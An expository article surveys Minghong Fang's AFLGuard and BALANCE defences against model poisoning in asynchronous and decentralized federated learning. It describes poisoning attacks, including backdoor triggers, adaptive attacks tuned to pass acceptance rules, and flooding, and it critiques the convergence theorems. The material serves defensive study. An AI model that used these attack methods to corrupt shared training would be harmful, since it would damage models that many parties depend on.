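# Minghong Fang's defences against poisoning in asynchronous and decentralized federated learning

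## Federated learning, poisoning attacks and the limits of batch defences

Federated learning (FL) trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners. Each owner, or client, trains on its own data and passes on only the resulting model or an update to a shared model. Google uses FL for next-word prediction on its Gboard phone keyboard, and the bank WeBank uses it to predict credit risk. Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding FL Defenses*, distinguish two kinds of deployment. In cross-device FL, the clients are thousands to billions of phones or sensors, and each training round uses a tiny fraction of them. In cross-silo FL, up to about a hundred organisations, such as banks or hospitals, all take part in every round.

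Federated learning is designed so that nobody inspects the clients' data, which also leaves it open to attack. An attacker who controls a client can train it on false data, or skip training and send arbitrary numbers. The usual defence collects contributions from many clients and compares them to find outliers. Minghong Fang of the University of Louisville and various co-authors have built defences for two kinds of system in which that comparison fails: servers that apply each contribution as it arrives, and networks that have no server.

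### Three ways to organise the training

In standard, synchronous FL, a server keeps the shared model and training runs in rounds. The server sends the current model, a long list of numbers written θ, to some or all clients. Each client adjusts the model to fit its own data a little better and returns the difference, called its model update. The server waits for the updates, combines them using an aggregation rule and changes the model accordingly. The most common rule, FedAvg, averages the updates, weighting each by how much data the client holds.

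Such a server moves at the pace of its slowest clients. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *AFLGuard*, call this the straggler problem, and note that ignoring the late updates wastes the clients' computing and makes the model less accurate. Asynchronous FL removes the wait. Whenever any client's update g arrives, the server applies it at once:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η·g

Here t counts the server's steps, and the learning rate η sets the size of each step. The update g is a gradient, the direction in which the client's error rises fastest, so the server subtracts it. However, the client computed g on an older model, θ(t−τ), where τ is the delay. If a client downloads version 100 and seven other updates arrive while it works, the server applies its update to version 107, so the delay is 7. The server then sends the new model back to that client, which starts again while the others keep working.

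Decentralized FL does away with the server altogether. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning*, give three reasons for wanting this. A server is a single point of failure, open to crashes and attacks. It becomes a communication bottleneck as the number of clients grows. And every client has to trust it, since it can change their models at will. Without a server, each client trains its own model, sends it to its neighbours in a communication graph and receives theirs. It then mixes the two sources:

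new model = α·(own model) + (1−α)·(average of neighbours' models)

with α between 0 and 1 setting how much the client relies on itself. There is no shared model at the end, only one model per client. A defence therefore has to work for every benign client, and the decentralized experiments report the error of the worst-off one.

### What the attacker sends, and what the attacker knows

A poisoning attack corrupts the trained model through false training data or false updates. An untargeted attack is meant to raise the overall error rate, while a targeted attack is meant to change particular predictions and leave the rest unchanged. The same few attacks appear throughout the experiments on Fang's defences.

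Label flipping is the simplest attack. The malicious client follows the normal training procedure but uses wrong labels. In the AFLGuard experiments, images of the digit 1 are labelled 8, and in the decentralized experiments, class 3 becomes class 5. The resulting update is a real gradient for the wrong task, and the damage is often mild. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Fang and colleagues found that label flipping raised the error rate of undefended asynchronous training from 0.05 to 0.09. The Gaussian attack, in which malicious clients send random numbers centred on zero, raised it to 0.91, about the same as guessing among ten digits. The reversed-gradient attack is as destructive. A malicious client computes its true gradient and multiplies it by a negative number, −10 in the AFLGuard experiments, so that the server changes the model in a direction that increases its loss.

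These attacks are all untargeted. In a backdoor attack, the malicious client copies some of its training examples, adds a trigger to each copy (such as a small patch in the corner of an image) and labels the copies with a class the attacker chose. It trains on both the originals and the copies, then scales up its update so that averaging with honest updates does not dilute it. If the attack works, the final model behaves normally except on inputs containing the trigger, which it classifies as the attacker's chosen class.

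In an adaptive attack, the attacker uses the defence's rule for accepting updates to look for harmful ones that will pass it. For AFLGuard, the experimenters adapted a general method from Fang, Cao and colleagues' *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019). For the decentralized defence, they used a different method, which makes small changes to the benign clients' models. Attacks with the same name can therefore differ in strength. The noise in the "Gaussian" attack, for example, has a standard deviation of 200 in one paper but a variance of 200 (a standard deviation of about 14) in the other.

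The experimenters usually assume an attacker with full knowledge, who sees the training data and updates of all clients, including benign ones, and knows the defence and its settings. In decentralized FL the attacker also knows the communication graph. The attacker cannot take over the server or change the graph. Fang's papers differ on how realistic this is. The 2019 paper acknowledges that full knowledge has limited applicability in practice and uses it to estimate an upper bound on the threat. Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?*, call a similar attacker "worst-case but realistic", because a server may publish its rule and an attacker may eavesdrop on the clients' connections. The earlier view seems safer, since eavesdropping on every client would be difficult.

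Full knowledge also describes only what an attacker could use. A label-flipping client doesn't use it, so a defence that survives label flipping "under full knowledge" has been shown to withstand only label flipping. Adaptive attacks do use this knowledge. The usual test makes 20% of the clients malicious, which Khan and colleagues describe as a common benchmark.

### How a batch rule finds the outlier

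A single malicious client can move a plain average anywhere. Researchers have therefore proposed Byzantine-robust rules, which should still yield an accurate model when some clients behave arbitrarily. The coordinate-wise median, the trimmed mean and Krum are the three standard points of comparison. Suppose a model has two parameters and receives updates from five clients, one of them malicious.

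| | First parameter | Second parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Client A | 0.9 | −0.4 |
| Client B | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Client C | 1.1 | −0.7 |
| Client D | 1.2 | −0.5 |
| Client E (malicious) | −50 | 40 |
| **Mean** | −9.16 | 7.58 |
| **Median** | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| **Trimmed mean** | 1.0 | −0.47 |
| **Krum** | 1.0 | −0.5 |

The mean points the wrong way in both parameters. The median sorts each column separately and takes the middle value, which excludes E's numbers because they fall at the ends. The trimmed mean also sorts each column, then removes a fixed number of values from each end (one, here) and averages the rest. Krum works on whole updates. With n clients of which at most f are malicious, it adds up each update's squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours and keeps the update with the smallest sum. Here it uses two neighbours for each update. B has the smallest sum, 0.06, so Krum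 returns B's update unchanged; E's sum is over 8,000.

E still lowers the median of the first column from 1.05 to 1.0. The attacker would get the same result by sending 0.85 instead of −50, and 0.85 looks almost honest. The attack in the 2019 paper, which Fang co-wrote at Iowa State University, builds on this. The attacker works out which way each parameter would move without interference, then sends values just beyond the most extreme honest value in the opposite direction. Each shift is small, but the shifts add up over many rounds. Against Krum, the attacker makes the malicious models nearly identical, so that they count as one another's near neighbours and Krum picks one of them.

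Fang and colleagues tested the attack on a neural network for MNIST with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and a fully informed attacker. The error rate rose from 0.11 to 0.77 under Krum, from 0.06 to 0.32 under the median and from 0.06 to 0.23 under the trimmed mean. Gaussian noise had barely changed the error rate under any of the three rules. The attack did not contradict the rules' mathematical guarantees. For the median and trimmed mean, these guarantees give the rate at which the error shrinks with more data and more clients, but only up to a constant factor, and a large constant allows a lot of damage.

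Differences between honest clients give attackers even more room. FL data are typically non-IID, meaning that they differ systematically from client to client, as one person's photographs differ from another's. Honest updates therefore vary, and Fang and colleagues argue that attackers can hide malicious updates within that variation.

### When there is no batch to compare

If E's update reaches an asynchronous server on its own, the median is just that update's value, so −50 goes straight into the model. The trimmed mean has nothing left to average after trimming, and Krum has no neighbours to measure distances to. The server could hold updates back until it has several. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SecureAFL*, describe existing methods that do this, either by filling buffers or by "semi-asynchronous" training, which waits for a batch of delayed updates. But this brings back some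 of the waiting that asynchronous FL was meant to remove, and the updates in the batch still come from different versions of the model.

That second difficulty is the more stubborn one, because delay makes honest updates look suspicious. Take a model with one parameter and an error of ½θ², whose gradient is simply θ. A client downloads the model at θ = 2 and computes the gradient 2. By the time this arrives, other updates have moved the model to θ = 0.5, where a fresh gradient would be 0.5. The honest update is four times too large, as though somebody had scaled it up. If the model has overshot to −0.5, the honest update even points the wrong way, exactly like a reversed gradient. Gao and colleagues put a limit on the effect. The distance between a client's delayed gradient and its fresh one is at most

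L·η·(‖g(t−τ)‖ + … + ‖g(t−1)‖)

where L caps how quickly the gradient can change as the model moves, and the bracket adds up the sizes of all the updates that the server applied in the meantime. Longer delays and larger steps loosen the limit. So does a large malicious update that slips through, since it can throw off every honest update still on its way.

In the decentralized case, each client receives its neighbours' models together, which gives it a batch of sorts, but the batch is small and the client has only a "partial view" of the network. Suppose 4 of 20 clients are malicious and every client has ten neighbours. One client may have no malicious neighbours while another has four, or 40% of its batch, and neither can tell which case it is in. This makes it hard to use Krum and the trimmed mean, which take the expected number of malicious contributions as a parameter.

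Fang and colleagues tested the batch rules on a decentralized network, and gave Krum and the trimmed mean the true proportion of malicious neighbours. On MNIST, under an attack designed against the median and trimmed mean, the worst benign client had an error rate of 0.63 with the median, 0.81 with the trimmed mean and 0.15 with Krum. Krum's figure rose to 0.90 when malicious clients trained on examples whose features were random noise. On a ring, where each client has two neighbours, Gaussian noise raised the error rate to 0.90 under all three rules. The median of two numbers is their midpoint, so one malicious neighbour can move it to any value.

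Synchronous FL already had a way to judge updates without comparing clients with each other, though it had served a different purpose. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, blamed the failures of the robust rules on the lack of a "root of trust", which left the server unable to rule out any client as malicious. Fang was by then at Ohio State University. FLTrust, which appeared at a security conference in 2021, gives the server a small clean dataset, which can have fewer than 100 examples. In each round the server computes its own update from these data and scores every client's update by the cosine of the angle between the two, setting negative scores to zero. It then rescales the clients' updates to the length of its own and averages them, weighted by score. If the server's update were (1.0, −0.5), client E's would point the opposite way and get a score of zero. In one MNIST test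 with 60% of clients malicious and an adaptive attack, FLTrust kept the error rate at 0.04, the same as FedAvg without any attack.

FLTrust still averages a batch, but it scores each client's update using only that update and the server's own. AFLGuard applies this idea to asynchronous servers, checking each update as it arrives against a small trusted dataset. Someone has to collect that data, and Fang and colleagues themselves later objected that a server can hardly know how its clients' data are distributed. A decentralized network has no server to hold such a dataset, so in BALANCE, the 2024 defence, each client uses its own model as the reference.

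## AFLGuard, 2022: checking each update against a small trusted dataset

Fang and colleagues presented AFLGuard at ACSAC, a computer security conference, in December 2022. In AFLGuard, the server computes its own update from about 100 clean examples and compares each client's update with it.

### Earlier asynchronous defences

The AFLGuard experiments include three older defences for asynchronous servers: Kardam, BASGD and Zeno++. Kardam, which Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Asynchronous Byzantine Machine Learning (the case of SGD)*, measures how abruptly a client's gradient changes. The server divides the change in the gradient since the client's last update by the change in the model over the same period, and rejects the update if the result is high compared with other clients' results. A second filter stops a few fast clients from supplying most of the accepted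 updates. Kardam tolerates up to about a third of clients being malicious. However, when Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019) tested it for their paper *Zeno++*, it rejected nearly 99% of honest updates along with all the malicious ones.

Yang and Li (2021), in *BASGD*, went back to comparing clients with each other. The server sorts incoming updates into buffers according to which client sent them, and averages the contents of each buffer. It changes the model only once every buffer holds at least one update, using the median or trimmed mean of these averages. Clients don't have to wait for this, because the server immediately sends each one the latest model. The buffers can also spread the damage from malicious clients. The extended version of the paper, *Buffered Asynchronous SGD for Byzantine Learning* (2020), uses an example with 15 clients and 5 buffers. If 3 of the 15 are malicious (the usual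 20%) and they fall into different buffers, they can corrupt three of the five averages, so the median gives no protection.

Zeno++ is the closest relative of AFLGuard. The server holds a small validation dataset and computes a gradient v from it. It rescales each client's gradient g to the length of v and accepts it if

γ⟨v, g⟩ − ρ‖g‖² ≥ −γε

Here γ is the learning rate and ⟨v, g⟩ is the inner product, which is positive when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. The first term estimates how much the step would reduce the error on the validation data. The second penalises large steps, ρ sets the size of the penalty, and ε allows some slack. Xie and colleagues proved that Zeno++ converges with any number of malicious clients, even for non-convex problems such as neural networks, but in their experiments it rejected about half of the honest updates.

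Fang and colleagues describe Zeno++ more simply, as a rule that accepts any update less than 90 degrees from the server's. They object that delays and differences in data can push an honest client's update past 90 degrees. AFLGuard therefore checks direction and length together, and applies accepted updates without rescaling them. By their description, the Zeno++ baseline in their experiments omits the slack ε, which was meant to let more updates through, so the comparison may make Zeno++ look somewhat worse than it is.

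### The attacker and the clean data

The attacker in the AFLGuard paper controls some clients, either by compromising real ones or by adding fake ones, and can send any update. In the tests, the attacker has full knowledge, including of λ, the threshold that AFLGuard uses to accept updates. The server is honest and holds a small, clean trusted dataset. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that AFLGuard may fail if someone poisons this dataset.

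Fang and coauthors argue that the trusted dataset is practical because a service provider can collect and check a small number of examples by hand. Google, for instance, could collect typing data for Gboard from its own employees. They add that the trusted data need not follow the same distribution as the clients' data, as long as the two do not differ too much.

Other researchers question this assumption. *Buffered Asynchronous SGD for Byzantine Learning* objects that keeping data on the server increases the risk of privacy leaks and may create legal problems. Otsuka, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying Asynchronous SGD via Soft Throttling*, suggest that it may make distributed training less efficient, and Gao and colleagues call the assumption often unrealistic. The privacy objection is weaker when employees volunteer the data. But employees may type differently from the public,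 so the server would then rely on AFLGuard's tolerance for unrepresentative data.

### The acceptance rule

When a client's update g_client arrives, the server does the following:

1. It retrieves its own update, g_server, which it has computed from the trusted dataset.
2. It checks whether ‖g_client − g_server‖ ≤ λ‖g_server‖, where the bars denote length.
3. If so, it applies the update as usual. If not, it leaves the model as it is.
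4. In either case, it sends the current model back to the client, which starts work again.

In the experiments, the server recomputes g_server once every ten iterations instead of for every client update that arrives. This keeps the extra work small but means that the server's own update is also slightly out of date.

Suppose g_server is (1.0, −0.5), which has a length of 1.12, and λ is 1.5. The server then accepts any update within 1.68 of g_server. An honest update of (0.9, −0.4) is only 0.14 away, so it passes. The malicious update from the earlier example, (−50, 40), is 65 away and fails. But an attacker who knows the rule could send (−0.5, 0.25). This update points in the opposite direction to g_server, but it is 1.68 away, just within the limit.

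AFLGuard can also reject honest updates. In the earlier one-parameter example, a delayed client sent a gradient of 2 when a fresh gradient would have been 0.5. If the server's own update is fresh, the difference is 1.5, which exceeds the limit of 0.75, so the server discards the client's update. A larger λ would let this update through but would also let attackers send updates that differ more from the server's.

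### What a threshold above 1 lets through

The server accepts every update inside a ball centred on g_server, with radius λ‖g_server‖. If λ is below 1, the ball does not reach the origin, and every accepted update moves the model at least partly in the direction of g_server. If λ is above 1, the ball contains the origin and some reversed updates. An update −c·g_server is (1 + c)‖g_server‖ away from g_server, so it passes whenever c is at most λ − 1.

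How much harm can these reversed updates do? Fang and colleagues do not calculate this, but an idealised case gives a rough answer. Suppose that every honest update equals g_server, and that a share f of the arriving updates is malicious, each one reversed and as long as the rule allows. Measured in units of g_server, each honest update moves the model forward by 1 and each malicious update moves it back by λ − 1. The average progress per update is

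(1 − f) − f(λ − 1) = 1 − λf

which reaches zero at f = 1/λ. The table gives this break-even share for several values of λ, along with the longest update that the server accepts in each direction, as a multiple of its own.

| λ | Same direction | At right angles | Reversed | Break-even share of malicious updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | none | none | none |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
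| 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 67% |
| 1.8 | 2.8 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 56% |
| 5.0 | 6.0 | 4.9 | 4.0 | 20% |

The experiments use λ = 1.5 and λ = 1.8. With 20% of updates malicious and λ = 1.5, average progress falls to 0.7 of normal, so training slows but still moves in the right direction. In practice, honest updates scatter around g_server and the server rejects some of them, which would lower the break-even share. But the attacker has to estimate g_server, since the paper does not list the trusted dataset among what the attacker knows.

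The share f refers to arriving updates, so an attacker can raise it without controlling more clients. A malicious client doesn't need to train, so it can reply as soon as it receives a model. If 20% of clients are malicious and each sends updates eight times as often as an honest client, they supply two thirds of all updates, which is the break-even share for λ = 1.5. For λ = 1.8, sending five times as often is enough. Otsuka and colleagues call this a flooding attack. In their experiments, 5 malicious clients out of 25 sent between a third and 94% of the updates. They did not test AFLGuard, and none of the attacks in the AFLGuard paper involves flooding.

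Damaskinos and colleagues had already argued that no asynchronous defence can work if it accepts unlimited successive updates from one client and delays have no limit. They did not consider a server with its own data. AFLGuard's trusted data offer a way round the problem when λ is below 1, because even a long run of malicious updates then has to move the model partly in the server's direction. This constraint no longer holds when λ is above 1, so a long run of malicious updates can again defeat the defence.

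### The convergence theorem

Fang and colleagues claim that AFLGuard is robust to an arbitrary number of malicious clients, and support this with a theorem. It concerns the distance between the current model θ(t) and the best possible model θ*. With probability at least 1 − β,

‖θ(t) − θ*‖ ≤ (1 − q)^t · ‖θ(0) − θ*‖ + 4ηΓ(λ + 1)/q

where

q = 1 − √(1 − 2ημL/(μ + L)) − ηLλ − 8ηΛ(λ + 1)

The first term shrinks with training if q lies between 0 and 1. The second is the error floor, which remains however long training runs. As before, L limits how quickly the gradient changes, and μ is the least curvature of the expected loss. Γ and Λ measure how far the server's gradient may differ from the true one because the trusted dataset is small.

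The theorem assumes that the expected loss is strongly convex (shaped like a bowl, with μ above zero), that random errors in the gradients are rarely extreme, and that clients' data are IID. It also requires trusted data from the same distribution, a newly computed server update each time, and a learning rate η of at most 2/(μ + L). Linear regression can satisfy the conditions on the loss and gradients, but Fang and colleagues note that neural networks may not.

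The proof compares each accepted update with a perfect gradient step. Strong convexity guarantees that after a perfect step, the distance to θ* is at most √(1 − 2ημL/(μ + L)) times what it was before. The actual update differs from the true gradient for two reasons: the client's update differs from the server's, and the server's differs from the truth. The acceptance rule limits the first difference to λ‖g_server‖. A statistical argument limits the second to 8Λ‖θ(t) − θ*‖ + 4Γ. Adding everything up gives

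‖θ(t+1) − θ*‖ ≤ (1 − q)‖θ(t) − θ*‖ + 4ηΓ(λ + 1)

and applying this repeatedly gives the theorem. The proof never asks who sent the update or how old it is, which is why the number of malicious clients and their delays do not appear in the result.

But the argument works only if q is positive. Even at the largest learning rate the theorem allows, this requires λ to be below μ/L, which is never more than 1. At small learning rates the limit approaches μ/(μ + L), which is at most one half. Fang and colleagues present a linear regression experiment as support for the theorem, with μ = L = 1 and η = 1/1600. With these values, λ would have to be below about 0.5 even if the trusted dataset were so large that Λ vanished, but they used 1.5. The bound therefore grows with each step, so the theorem provides no guarantee for this experiment.

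The trusted dataset is also too small to make q positive. The regression model has 100 parameters and the server has 100 trusted examples, so the paper's formula and constants give a Λ larger than 5, which makes q negative for every λ. A positive q would require millions of trusted examples. One step of the proof also requires Γ to be at most about 1.4 and Λ to be at most 1 in this setting. The theorem omits this condition, and Γ is about 2.7 here.

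In the paper's formulas, Γ and Λ both grow roughly with the square root of the ratio of model parameters to trusted examples, so a model with 100 times as many parameters needs about 100 times as many trusted examples to keep the same guarantee. This conflicts with Fang and colleagues' remark that the trusted dataset does not have to grow with the number of parameters.

The theorem also has an error in its step count. The proof covers only accepted updates, but the algorithm increases t after rejected ones too. If every client is malicious and sends enormous random numbers, the server rejects every update and the model never changes, yet the theorem implies that it approaches θ*. Letting t count only accepted updates fixes this, but the theorem then no longer shows how long training takes or guarantees that it makes any progress.

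With these corrections, a sound result still holds if λ is small and the trusted dataset is large. Every accepted update, whoever sent it, brings the model closer to θ* until the model nears the error floor. The bound is tightest at λ = 0, when the server accepts only exact copies of its own update. The bound therefore limits the harm that clients can do, but only the experiments can show whether their data improve the model.

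### Results against the baselines

Fang and colleagues tested AFLGuard on the artificial regression data and five real datasets: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), HAR (movements recorded by the smartphones of 30 people) and microscope images of colorectal cancer tissue. The tests used 30 to 100 clients, 20% of them malicious, and the server had 100 trusted examples. In the real datasets, the clients' data were non-IID and half of the trusted examples came from a single class. Client delays varied randomly between 0 and 10.

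In the regression test, AFLGuard ended up 0.18 from the true model under every attack, the same distance as undefended training without an attack. The theorem does not cover λ = 1.5, the value used in this test, so the results don't confirm it, but they are consistent with the idealised calculation, in which 20% malicious updates only slow training. The next table gives test error rates for MNIST and CIFAR-10.

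| | MNIST, no attack | MNIST, Gaussian | MNIST, adaptive | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, reversed gradient | CIFAR-10, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No defence** | 0.05 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.26 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| **Kardam** | 0.12 | 0.39 | 0.91 | 0.29 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| **BASGD** | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| **Zeno++** | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| **AFLGuard** | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.36 |

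On MNIST, Zeno++ performs almost as well as AFLGuard, and both perform far better than the two defences that don't use trusted data. The defences differ more clearly on CIFAR-10. AFLGuard doesn't increase the error rate there when all clients are honest, but the adaptive attack still raises it from 0.26 to 0.36. A backdoor attack on CIFAR-10 succeeded on 99% of trigger images without a defence and on 1% with AFLGuard.

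A server with clean data could also train on that data alone, without using its clients' updates. On MNIST this gave an error rate of 0.21, three times AFLGuard's rate under attack, so the clients' updates helped. The paper doesn't report the error rate of training alone for the other datasets.

The reversed-gradient attack is a weak test of the rule, because its factor of −10 usually makes malicious updates far too long to pass. At λ = 1.5, an update pointing exactly opposite to the server's passes only if the original gradient was less than a twentieth as long as the server's. The adaptive attack is a better test, but it is designed for a server that averages a batch of accepted updates, and it may not find the most harmful update to send to a server that applies them one at a time. With 45% of clients malicious, AFLGuard's error rate on MNIST stayed close to that of undefended training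 without an attack. That was the highest share tested, so the claim about an arbitrary number of malicious clients goes well beyond the experiments.

### Delay, threshold and unrepresentative data

On MNIST, AFLGuard's error rate hardly changed as the maximum client delay rose from 5 to 50, or as the server waited up to 200 iterations before renewing its own update. Zeno++ withstood the adaptive attack only up to a server delay of 80 iterations. Delay would probably matter more at learning rates above the 1/3200 used in these tests, because the model could move further while an update is on its way.

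The choice of λ mattered much more. At λ = 0.5, the server rejected so many honest updates that the error rate was high, yet the theorem requires values of about 0.5 or less when learning rates are low. At λ = 5, the reversed-gradient and adaptive attacks succeeded. The idealised break-even share of malicious clients for λ = 5 is 20%, the same share as in the test.

Fang and colleagues also varied how unrepresentative the trusted data were. In the most extreme case, all 100 examples came from one class. AFLGuard still worked surprisingly well on MNIST, with an error rate of 0.12 under the adaptive attack, against 0.90 for Zeno++. A λ above 1 probably helps here, because it lets AFLGuard accept honest updates that point in quite different directions from the server's. On HAR, though, the adaptive attack raised AFLGuard's error rate from 0.12 to 0.54, almost the same as Zeno++'s 0.55, and on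 the colorectal images it raised the rate from 0.34 to 0.62. When 80% of the trusted examples came from one class, the colorectal error rate under attack was already 0.51.

In all these tests, the experimenters chose λ using a validation set of 200 clean examples, separate from the trusted dataset and drawn from the same distribution as the clients' data. For MNIST, it held 20 examples of each digit. A real server with such a set could add it to its trusted data, which would then be three times as large and much more representative. The paper does not test how well AFLGuard works when the server has to choose λ without such a set.

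## BALANCE, 2024: each client uses its own model as the reference

Fang and colleagues presented BALANCE, a defence for networks without a server, at the computer security conference CCS in October 2024. After each round of local training, a client discards any neighbour's model that is too far from its own, then averages the rest. BALANCE compares whole models instead of the updates that AFLGuard compares, which greatly affects what an attacker can do.

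### The attacker and three earlier defences

The attacker in the BALANCE paper has full knowledge and can send a different false model to each neighbour, but cannot change the communication graph. Benign clients do not know how many of their neighbours are malicious. Fang and colleagues argue that earlier decentralized defences either need to know this number or require too much communication.

In UBAR, a client keeps the neighbours whose models are closest to its own, drops those whose loss is higher than its own, and averages the rest. Fang and colleagues say the number of neighbours kept in the first step depends on the share that are malicious. In *Screen Before You Fetch*, Rangwala, Azzedin and colleagues (2025) disagree that UBAR needs to know this share, but point out that UBAR has no convergence guarantee.

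LEARN applies the trimmed mean to both updates and models. In round t, clients combine their updates about log₂ t times before exchanging models once. By round 2,000, each round requires 11 exchanges of updates and one of models, while BALANCE needs a single exchange. LEARN also assumes that every client is connected to every other.

Self-centered clipping uses every neighbour's model. If a model is too far from the client's own, the client moves it closer along the same direction before using it. With a clipping radius of 1, a malicious model at distance 50 is treated as if it were at distance 1. The method has a convergence proof and doesn't require knowing the share of malicious neighbours, but every attacker keeps some influence, no matter how extreme its model is.

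### The acceptance rule

Client i accepts the model w_j from neighbour j if

‖w_i − w_j‖ ≤ γ·exp(−κt/T)·‖w_i‖

where w_i is its own model after local training, t is the current round and T is the total number of rounds. The parameter γ sets the initial limit and κ controls how quickly it tightens. The client then mixes its own model with the average of the accepted ones, as in ordinary decentralized training, giving its own model a weight of α.

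Fang and colleagues use γ = 0.3, κ = 1 and α = 0.5 for every dataset. A client whose model has length 10 accepts models up to 3.0 away at the start of training, 1.8 away halfway through and 1.1 away at the end. The limit tightens because honest models should become more alike as training converges. The angle between an accepted model and the client's own can be at most about 17 degrees at the start and 6 degrees at the end.

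BALANCE's initial limit is large compared with how much a model changes in one round. With the learning rate of 0.0003 used for MNIST, a gradient of length 10 moves the model by only 0.003, a thousandth of the initial limit of 3.0. A malicious model could undo hundreds of such steps and still pass, so the test is less strict than it looks next to AFLGuard, which can accept an update pointing the opposite way.

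The averaging step divides by the number of accepted models, so it is undefined if the client rejects every neighbour. This could easily happen on a ring, or when neighbours fail to send their models. Treating the missing average as zero would halve the client's model. Rangwala and colleagues instead have the client keep its own model, which is the sensible reading.

### What the theorems guarantee

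Fang and colleagues prove one theorem for strongly convex losses and another for non-convex ones. Both assume that the expected loss F is smooth, with L again bounding how quickly its gradient changes. They also assume that each benign client's gradient equals the gradient of F on average, with variance at most δ², and that the norms of benign clients' models and gradients are at most ψ and ρ, respectively. Both theorems require the learning rate η to be at most 1/(4L) and γ to be at most ρ/(Lψ(1−α)).

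In the strongly convex case, with curvature at least μ, the expected excess loss of any benign client after T rounds is at most

(1 − μη)^T·[F(w_i(0)) − F(w*)] + 2Lηδ²/μ + 2γρψ(1−α)/(μη)

where w* is the best possible model. In the non-convex case, the average squared length of the gradient over the T rounds is at most

2[F(w_i(0)) − F(w*)]/(ηT) + 4Lηδ² + 4γρψ(1−α)/η

The proof follows one client through a round. The client first takes an ordinary gradient step, which on average reduces its loss apart from some noise. Averaging then moves it towards its neighbours. Every accepted model is within γψ of its own, so this can move it by at most (1−α)γψ. The gradient is no longer than ρ, so the move can increase the loss by roughly ρ times that distance, and the limit on γ keeps the remaining error equally small. Together, these steps give

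(excess loss after) ≤ (1 − μη)·(excess loss before) + 2Lη²δ² + 2γρψ(1−α)

Applying this T times gives the first theorem.

Fang and colleagues conclude that attacks do not hurt the convergence rate, because the factor (1 − μη)^T is the same as in training without attackers. This is correct, but the rate only describes how quickly the effect of the starting model disappears. The last term, which comes from the neighbours, is part of the error floor. In ordinary training, a smaller learning rate lowers the error floor. In BALANCE, it lowers the noise term but raises the neighbour term, because the client takes smaller steps while its neighbours can still move its model just as far.

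At the default settings, the bound is also too loose to be useful. Strong convexity alone limits the excess loss to ρ²/(2μ). If the norm of w* is at most ψ, smoothness limits the gradient to 2Lψ, and the neighbour term can improve on ρ²/(2μ) only if γ(1−α) is less than ηL/2. Since η is at most 1/(4L), γ(1−α) must be below 1/8. Its default value is 0.15, so the theorem's bound is weaker than the one that already follows from its assumptions.

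The neighbour term is zero at α = 1, when the client ignores its neighbours. For any given α, the term is the same whether the neighbours are honest or malicious, because the proof treats any movement towards them as a possible error. The theorems, like AFLGuard's, therefore only limit harm and do not show that collaboration helps, though Fang and colleagues do not draw this conclusion.

This follows from the assumption about gradients, which Fang and colleagues acknowledge amounts to assuming IID data. If every client's data come from the same distribution, each client can approach w* by training alone. Collaboration could still reduce the noise in the gradients, but the bound doesn't include that benefit. The theorems also exclude the main reason to collaborate, which is that clients' data differ. They further assume that the benign clients remain connected when the malicious ones are removed.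 Fang and colleagues call this assumption critical, but their proofs never use it, because they follow each client separately.

Rangwala and colleagues later analysed the average of all honest clients' models and allowed the clients' data to differ. If clients weight each other symmetrically, the honest clients' moves towards one another cancel out in this average. The neighbour term then comes only from accepted malicious models and is zero if there are none. This analysis comes closer to showing the value of collaboration, but it requires honest clients to accept each other and stay connected in every round, and it uses different averaging weights from BALANCE.

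### Fang's experiments

Fang and colleagues tested BALANCE on artificial regression data, MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, HAR and CelebA, which contains photographs of celebrities' faces. They used 30 clients for HAR and 20 for each of the other datasets. In every case, 20% of the clients were malicious, and each client was connected to about half of the others. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, 80% of a typical client's data came from one class. The researchers compared BALANCE with eight other methods and used nine attacks, seven of them in the main comparison. The next table gives the highest error rate among benign clients on MNIST for some of these.

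| | Label flipping | Random features | Gaussian | Trim attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Plain averaging** | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| **FLTrust, adapted** | 0.11 | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.88 |
| **UBAR** | 0.14 | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| **LEARN** | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.57 |
| **Self-centered clipping** | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.91 |
| **BALANCE** | 0.10–0.11 | 0.10–0.11 | 0.10–0.11 | 0.10–0.11 |

The Trim attack is designed against the median and trimmed mean. BALANCE's error rate was 0.10 or 0.11 under all seven attacks in the main comparison, compared with 0.10 for plain averaging without an attack. When each client was limited to data from three classes, BALANCE's error rate was at most 0.14.

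The adapted version of FLTrust also uses the client's own model as its reference, but accepts any model less than 90 degrees away. The Trim attack raised this version's error rate to 0.88, so BALANCE's success must come largely from its much stricter limit on distance, not just from its choice of reference.

Clients that trained alone on MNIST had a worst error rate of 0.29. The rate was lower with BALANCE, which shows that collaboration under BALANCE helps, something the theorems do not show. The 0.29 figure is also a baseline for the tests in which 50% or 80% of the clients were malicious. A client that rejects every neighbour's model is immune to poisoning and should have an error rate of about 0.29, so only a lower rate shows that honest clients are still learning from each other. With 16 of 20 clients malicious, an honest client has at most three honest neighbours, so it has much less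 to gain from collaboration.

Fang and colleagues describe their adaptive attack as the most powerful of the seven. But the adapted FLTrust had an error rate of only 0.10 under it, compared with 0.88 under the Trim attack. BALANCE's good result therefore doesn't rule out a stronger attack designed around its acceptance limit.

### Attacks that stay within the limit

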